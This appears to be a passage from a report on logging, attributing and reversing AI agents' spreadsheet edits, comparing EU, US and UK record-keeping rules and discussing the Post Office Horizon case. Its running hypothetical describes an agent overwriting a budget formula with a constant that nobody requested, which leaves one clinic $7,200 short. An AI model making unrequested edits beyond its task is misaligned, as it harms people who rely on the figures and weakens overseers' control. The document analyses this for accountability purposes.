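Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require them to approve every action.

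In the clinic budget, a six-month period starting at the edit to F17 would end in May 2027, more than seven months before the budget year ends.

The duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must record | Retention | Human approval |
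|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2) | Companies that report to the SEC | Transactions, accurately and in reasonable detail | No period in the section | Management's authorisation, which can be general |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | US brokers and dealers | Changes to final records, times, and the individual "if applicable" | Six or three years for most records | None for an edit |
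| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Firms with electronic records under FDA rules | Times of entries and actions, with earlier information intact | As long as the record | None here, though other FDA rules require some signatures |
| EU Annex 11, 2011 version | Medicine makers | Relevant changes and deletions, depending on risk, with reasons | Follows the underlying record | A qualified person certifies each batch, not each edit |
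| US model-risk guidance, 2026 | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Information about models, but not about agents | None | None for an edit |
| UK SS1/23 | UK banks with approved internal models | An inventory and documentation of models | None | For models, not each edit |
| US federal records rules | Federal agencies | Decisions, actions and some drafts | Set by official schedules | None for an edit |
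| UK Aqua Book | Central government analysts | Assumptions and quality assurance | None | Sign-off of the analysis |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | Human oversight, not approval of each edit |

### One correction under two rules

Suppose someone types 125 into a cell at 9:15. At 10:42, an agent asked to check the sheet against its source documents finds that the person swapped two digits, so it changes the number to 152. The correction is right, and nobody objects to it.

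At a brokerage, the number might be a quantity of shares in the sheet that feeds the firm's daily record of trades. Rule 17a-4 requires an audit trail only for the final record. The SEC used almost this example in 2022 to explain that a firm needn't keep a trail of each update to its trading data during the day, and it deleted a phrase about "interim iterations" from the draft to clarify this. If the agent changes 125 to 152 before the day's record closes, the firm can lose the 125 without breaching the audit-trail requirement. If the agent makes the correction the next morning, after the record has closed, the firm must be able to re-create the version with 125.

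In a drug trial, the number might be a patient's systolic blood pressure, which a nurse enters directly in the workbook. The reading became an electronic record as soon as the nurse saved it, not that evening, so under 11.10(e) the agent's correction may not obscure it. The trial site must keep the original 125 and the time of the change for as long as it keeps the patient's record. For an experimental drug, that is often until two years after the FDA approves it for sale, which could be a decade after the reading.

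The rules also differ on who the entry must identify. The brokerage can argue that no individual modified the record, so the identity requirement isn't "applicable" and the agent's identifier is enough. The SEC wrote the exception with automated systems in mind, but it didn't discuss software that acts on one employee's request and selects which cells to change, so a cautious firm would log the employee too.

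The trial site has less room for interpretation. Section 11.10(e) doesn't itself require a name, but Zwetkow (*Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, 2015) concludes that each entry must be attributable to "the individual responsible for the direct data input". The nurse entered 125, but nobody directly entered 152. The site could name the person who requested the check or the one who accepted the result, but it has to decide which before an inspector asks. A company that wants one log design for all its workbooks should build it for the trial, because that log would also satisfy the brokerage's rule if the firm kept it long enough.

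### Whether the existing rules suffice

Regulators have mostly assumed that their existing rules are adequate. US banking agencies were relying on existing frameworks instead of writing new rules for AI, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026). In its November framework, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC also starts from the position that AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes.

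There is a good argument for rules that don't depend on a particular technology. A false revenue figure misleads investors equally whether a clerk, a macro or an agent entered it, and section 13(b)(2) holds the company responsible in all three cases. Rules tied to one technology can also become outdated. Brokers were paying for unalterable storage that served only the regulator. When the SEC replaced that requirement, trade associations wanted a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused and instead required firms to be able to produce the original record, which an examiner can test. That test works for an agent's edits without any change to the wording.

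Many of these rules assume an identifiable human editor. Part 11 refers to operators, the laboratory rule requires a responsible individual, and section 13(b)(5) depends on what a person knew. An institution could comply with the wording of such a rule by logging only the person who asked an agent for an edit, or only the person who accepted it.

Both sides can cite the SEC's 2022 amendment. The SEC fit automation into an old rule by changing a few words, but the words did need changing, and the change only dealt with cases where no individual is the actor. An agent that works on someone's instruction falls between those cases and the ones where an individual acts.

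On balance, the existing rules adequately cover the accuracy of figures but are weak on attribution. They already hold institutions responsible for wrong numbers, and the stricter ones require them to keep the old values. But none of the rules in the table expressly requires an ordinary spreadsheet agent's log to name both the AI system and the person who asked for the edit, or to include the prompt. A regulator could close this gap by adding a sentence to an existing rule, much as the SEC did, without creating a separate regime for AI. Until then, each institution has to set this requirement in its own policy and decide whether the log should name the person who asked for the edit or the one who approved it.

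## Using the record to trace, reverse and answer for a change

An institution finds out how good its log is when somebody disputes a figure. Suppose that happens in the clinic example on 22 November 2027, a year after the agent's edit. The department set inflation at 4% in March, and the manager of clinic C-113 has noticed that every clinic's budget rose except hers. She asks for the missing $7,200. C-113's budget has also moved to F18, because a colleague inserted a row for a new clinic in May.

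### Tracing a disputed figure

An investigator can work through the dispute in seven steps:

1. Write down the disputed figure, the workbook version and cell it came from, and the figure the manager expected.
2. Preserve the evidence. Export the edit history before copying or replacing the workbook, because either can clear Excel's list of changes. Then save a read-only copy, stop any scheduled deletion of logs and old versions, and ask the AI vendor to keep its records.
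3. List the cells that the figure depends on, and the cells those depend on, back to the typed inputs.
4. Find the last direct change to each cell, allowing for rows that have moved.
5. Match each change to the AI tool's log by its task identifier, or by user, workbook and time if it has none.
6. Identify who requested the change, who approved it and what each of them could see.
7. Recalculate the workbook without the change to measure its effect.

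F18 holds a constant, so it has no dependencies to trace. The investigator first has to look at the formula in a neighbouring row to see which cells the budget should depend on.

If the department has saved versions but no log of changes, she can still find when the formula disappeared. She opens a copy of the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, changes the inflation rate, and sees whether C-113's budget changes. If it does, the formula disappeared later; if not, it was already gone. Each test halves the number of versions left to check, so eight tests are enough for 200 versions, provided nobody restored the formula and lost it again in between.

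Matching the edit to the AI tool's log needs care when the two share no task identifier. Anthropic warns that the session identifier in its Excel telemetry is not sent to the model provider, which receives a different identifier for the saved chat. An investigator will find nothing if she searches the provider's log for the session identifier, and might wrongly conclude that the session never took place. She should search for the request identifier instead. Even then, a match in time only suggests a connection, and she needs to find the instruction that wrote to the cell to confirm it.

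### The same error with two different records

With a full record, the investigator finds the row inserted in May and works out that F18 used to be F17. She then uses the task identifier in F17's change record to find Okafor's prompt, the script that wrote 928,800 and Meyer's approval.

The investigator then measures the effect:

`effect of the edit = result with the edit - result without it`

In version 42, both results are $928,800, so the effect is zero. In the version saved after the March change, they are $928,800 and $936,000, so the effect is −$7,200. If she tested only version 42, she would conclude that the edit did no harm, so she has to repeat the calculation for each version people relied on.

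Reversing the March change instead would also close the gap, because 928,800 is the right budget at 3.2% inflation. So she needs the requests and approvals, as well as the arithmetic, to tell which of the two changes was the mistake. They show that the department decided on 4% and that nobody asked for the constant.

She can prove that the agent overwrote the formula, that the request didn't call for it, and that the clinic's budget was $7,200 too low from March. She can't prove why the model did it, or that Okafor typed the prompt, since somebody else might have been using her account.

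Suppose the department kept only a history of values, with the time and user account for each, and no old copies of the workbook. Excel's own list of changes is no help, because it dropped the November entry six days before the complaint.

The history shows that C-113's budget rose to $928,800 on 16 November 2026, by the same percentage as every other clinic's, so the formula appears to have been working that morning. On 8 March the other 39 budgets rose again, but C-113's did not. The investigator can prove that the cell now holds a constant and that the budget should be $936,000. She can also show that the formula disappeared during the 112 days between those dates, but not who or what removed it.

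If nine people edited the workbook during that time, she has nine suspects. The analyst who typed 4% on 8 March did what the department wanted, but is the most obvious suspect because the budget first became wrong then.

### Undoing one edit

Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief at Aptitude Software, told The Daily Upside that a process that can produce an accounting entry should also have a way to reverse a mistake. Microsoft directs users to Version History when they want to restore several changes at once, which works well if somebody spots the fault before colleagues have edited the file. A year later, restoring version 41 would bring back the formula but discard other people's work since then, including the new clinic and the 4% rate. It is better to open the old version separately and recover only the formula.

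The ordinary undo command isn't suitable for reversing a single earlier edit, because most programs use linear undo, which reverses the latest action first. Selective undo reverses one earlier action and leaves later ones alone. In an example from Union College, a user changes a font, checks the spelling and then creates a table. Selective undo can restore the old font without removing the table.

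For shared files, *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) distinguishes global undo, which reverses the latest edit by anyone, from local undo, which reverses the user's own latest edit. Most applications seem to use local undo, because with global undo a user can revert a colleague's work on another page without noticing. But if an agent edits under Okafor's name, the software may treat its edits and hers as a single sequence. She might then have to undo her own corrections before she can undo the agent's mistake.

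The department can instead use the change record to reverse the edit by hand. It should first check that the cell still holds the agent's value. F18 still holds 928,800, so nobody has replaced the constant since. The agent also changed inflation from 2.5% to 3.2%, but somebody has since typed 4%, so reversing the whole task would wrongly return the rate to 2.5%.

The old formula also has to fit the current layout. *Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025) describes an experimental data platform that handles this automatically through projection, which rewrites an operation so that it "does the same thing" after another operation has intervened. In the clinic budget, a row was inserted in May, so the formula to restore changes from `=D17*E17*(1+Assumptions!$B$4)` to `=D18*E18*(1+Assumptions!$B$4)`. Pasting the logged formula into F18 unchanged would give C-113 the budget of the clinic above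 it.

Some edits can't be reversed on their own. In Baseline, adding an item to a list depends on the operation that created the list, so the software can't remove that operation and keep the item. Similarly, if an agent adds a column and staff spend six months filling it in, reversing the agent's edit would delete those entries unless staff moved them first.

A history that records only values is useless for this repair. Just before the agent's edit, F17 contained a formula that returned 928,800, so writing back the previous value would leave the same constant in place.

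Whoever makes the correction should first test it on a copy and confirm that only C-113's budget and the totals change. The correction then goes into the log as a new edit, with its own requester and approver and a reference to the faulty edit, whose entry stays in the log.

### When people have already relied on the figure

Suppose that in June a colleague noticed C-113 was short of money and added $5,000 in a separate adjustment cell. If the department now restores the formula and leaves the adjustment, the clinic will get $941,000, even though it is owed only $2,200 beyond the adjustment. Tracing formulas wouldn't reveal this, because the adjustment is a typed number that doesn't refer to F18. The investigator has to search for later edits about the same clinic and ask the people who made them what they were for.

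The wrong figure may also have spread to other files. If a draft budget for 2028 takes the 2027 figures and adds 3%, C-113 starts the new year $7,416 short, even after somebody corrects the old workbook. The department needs to find every report, linked workbook and emailed copy that used the figure.

The department can't reverse decisions the way it can reverse a spreadsheet edit. If the clinic cut a nurse's hours in spring to stay within its budget, a correction in November won't bring back the missed appointments. The department can issue a corrected budget, tell everyone who received the old one, and decide whether to pay the difference this year or next. It should also keep the wrong version, because the clinic relied on that version when it cut the hours.

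### The Post Office Horizon cases

The investigator who relied on the value history could easily have blamed the wrong analyst. The Post Office made a similar mistake on a huge scale when it blamed its subpostmasters, who ran its branches under contract.

Horizon was the sales and accounting system that the Post Office introduced across its branches in 2000. The computer company Fujitsu operated it. It was neither a spreadsheet nor an AI system. Every four or five weeks, subpostmasters had to compare their cash and stock with Horizon's figures. If they had less than Horizon showed, they had to pay the difference at once or agree to pay it over time before they could open for the next period.

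Many said that the software was wrong, and a group of them sued. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), a High Court ruling on how the system worked, Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. In September 2005, for example, a bug left the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk £6,414.46 short. Horizon's support centre agreed that the system had been at fault, but a Post Office accounts team refused to set aside the part of the shortage that came from faulty transfers. In February 2006, a Fujitsu specialist wrote that the bug had "been around for years".

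Fujitsu's staff could also remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

An access role called APPSUP let its holders do almost anything on the system. Fujitsu's internal documents reserved it for temporary use in extreme circumstances, but the whole support team had it for years. Staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once per working day. Another Fujitsu witness expected most of these uses were support work that didn't change transactions, but he hadn't examined the logs.

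The logs wouldn't have settled the matter. Fujitsu kept none for these privileged users before 2009, and the logs it kept from then until July 2015 recorded only when somebody logged on and off. The experts for both sides agreed that even the later logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access. Fujitsu also had documents that recorded some remote changes, but staff wrote a fair number of them after the event, and in many cases the person who raised the document was also supposed to monitor the change.

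Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60. They could not record a dispute in Horizon, which was deliberately designed without a "dispute" button, so they had to telephone a helpline. Fraser held that nobody could criticise them for "accepting" an entry if they had no choice.

Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, said that when Fujitsu couldn't explain a shortfall, it assumed the subpostmaster was to blame. The judge accepted his evidence. In one case, support staff recorded the cause as user error even though the Post Office's auditors had ruled that out.

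The consequences included about 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, as described in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress, was convicted of false accounting and had to pay the Post Office £36,000 that she didn't owe.

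Problems with the evidence continued long after the trial. According to The Independent, a Fujitsu developer told the inquiry that audit data supplied for a Court of Appeal case lacked 13 transactions. Fujitsu staff had reinserted the transactions remotely in 2008, a month after the subpostmaster reported them missing. The volumes that trace the decisions behind the scandal were still unpublished in July 2026, when the inquiry's chair said he needed some more months (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

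An agent with delegated access creates a similar risk, because its edits can appear under its user's name. Unlike the subpostmasters, who had no part in Fujitsu's remote changes, Okafor asked the agent to act, and today's AI transcripts record far more than Fujitsu's logs did. But in both cases, the name on an entry identifies the account credited with the change, not always whoever made it.

If the record can't show whether Okafor or the agent made an edit, the investigator should write "unknown" instead of naming Okafor by default. Okafor should have access to the same logs as the investigator and be allowed to mark an entry as disputed without first accepting it. The institution should bear the consequences of an error that nobody can attribute, because it chose the tool and decided what to log.

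### Who answers for the edit

Even a complete record leaves several people who might share responsibility for the lost formula:

| Party | What they control | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (Okafor) | The request and the files she supplies | An unclear request, or a fault she saw and didn't report |
| Approver (Meyer) | Whether to release the budget | Releasing it without using the checks available to her |
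| Person who configured the agent | Its permissions, instructions and approval settings | Letting it write to formula cells |
| Institution | The choice of tool, staffing, deadlines and logs | Giving the approver no list of changed formulas, or no time to read it |
| Vendor | The model, the add-in and the documentation | Faults it knew about or promised to prevent, as far as the contract and the law allow |

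Okafor has a good defence because her request was clear and concerned a different cell. The person who configured the agent has a weaker one, as a narrower permission would have blocked the edit. The vendor built a product that overwrote a formula without being asked, but its contract may limit what it owes. An institution that ignored advice to check the results will also struggle to recover much.

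Many institutions will still want one person to answer for the figures, usually whoever signs them. Paqvalén told The Daily Upside that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's."

The clinic's manager needs somebody who can explain the error and correct it, and she shouldn't have to work out which of five parties to approach. When responsibility is spread widely, each party can blame another. A signatory can also refuse to sign until the department provides a proper list of changes, and is more likely to insist on one if her own reputation is at stake.

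The main objection is that the signatory may have had no real chance of finding the fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe cases where people wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

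Elish's cases don't show how often this happens in finance departments, but Meyer's position fits the description. She saw only a summary and a total, and the total was right. To find the lost formula, she would have had to open one particular cell out of hundreds, with no reason to suspect it. If her approval screen had shown "formula replaced by a number in F17" and she had clicked past it, blaming her would be much fairer.

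Both arguments are partly right because they concern different things. Meyer can reasonably be expected to explain the error to the clinic and make sure somebody corrects it. Whether she was at fault and should be penalized depends on what she could practically have checked. Dean Quiambao, an accounting partner quoted in the same Daily Upside article, says a reviewer has to understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it. A reviewer also needs enough time and the freedom to say no, and an approver who receives 400 edits one hour before the deadline has neither.

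How much blame a signatory bears also depends on their power to change the system. A finance chief who signs accounts without adequate controls can usually pay for better ones, so "I had no way to check" is a weak excuse. It is a strong excuse if it comes from a finance manager who asked for a list of changed formulas and didn't get it. The department should keep the manager's request, because it may be the best evidence of where the fault lies.

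### What a log can't settle

The log can show that Okafor took the 3.2% rate from a memo dated 12 November, but not whether relying on that memo was reasonable. That depends on what other forecasts were available, how reliable the memo's author had been, and how much a wrong rate would cost. The department's later move to 4% doesn't prove that 3.2% was a bad choice in November. Somebody who understands health budgets has to judge the decision on what people knew at the time.

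It is also hard to tell from a log whether someone considered the edits before approving them. Timing can sometimes show that they didn't. If Meyer opened a list of 400 edits and approved it two seconds later, she can't have read it. But if the list was open for 20 minutes, she may have studied it carefully or been away from her desk.

A short note written at the time is better evidence. Meyer might have recorded, "Checked the rate against the memo and the total against last year. Did not check individual clinics." An investigator could test the first part by repeating both comparisons. The second part would show the department that nobody had reviewed F17 and make it harder to claim later that Meyer had.
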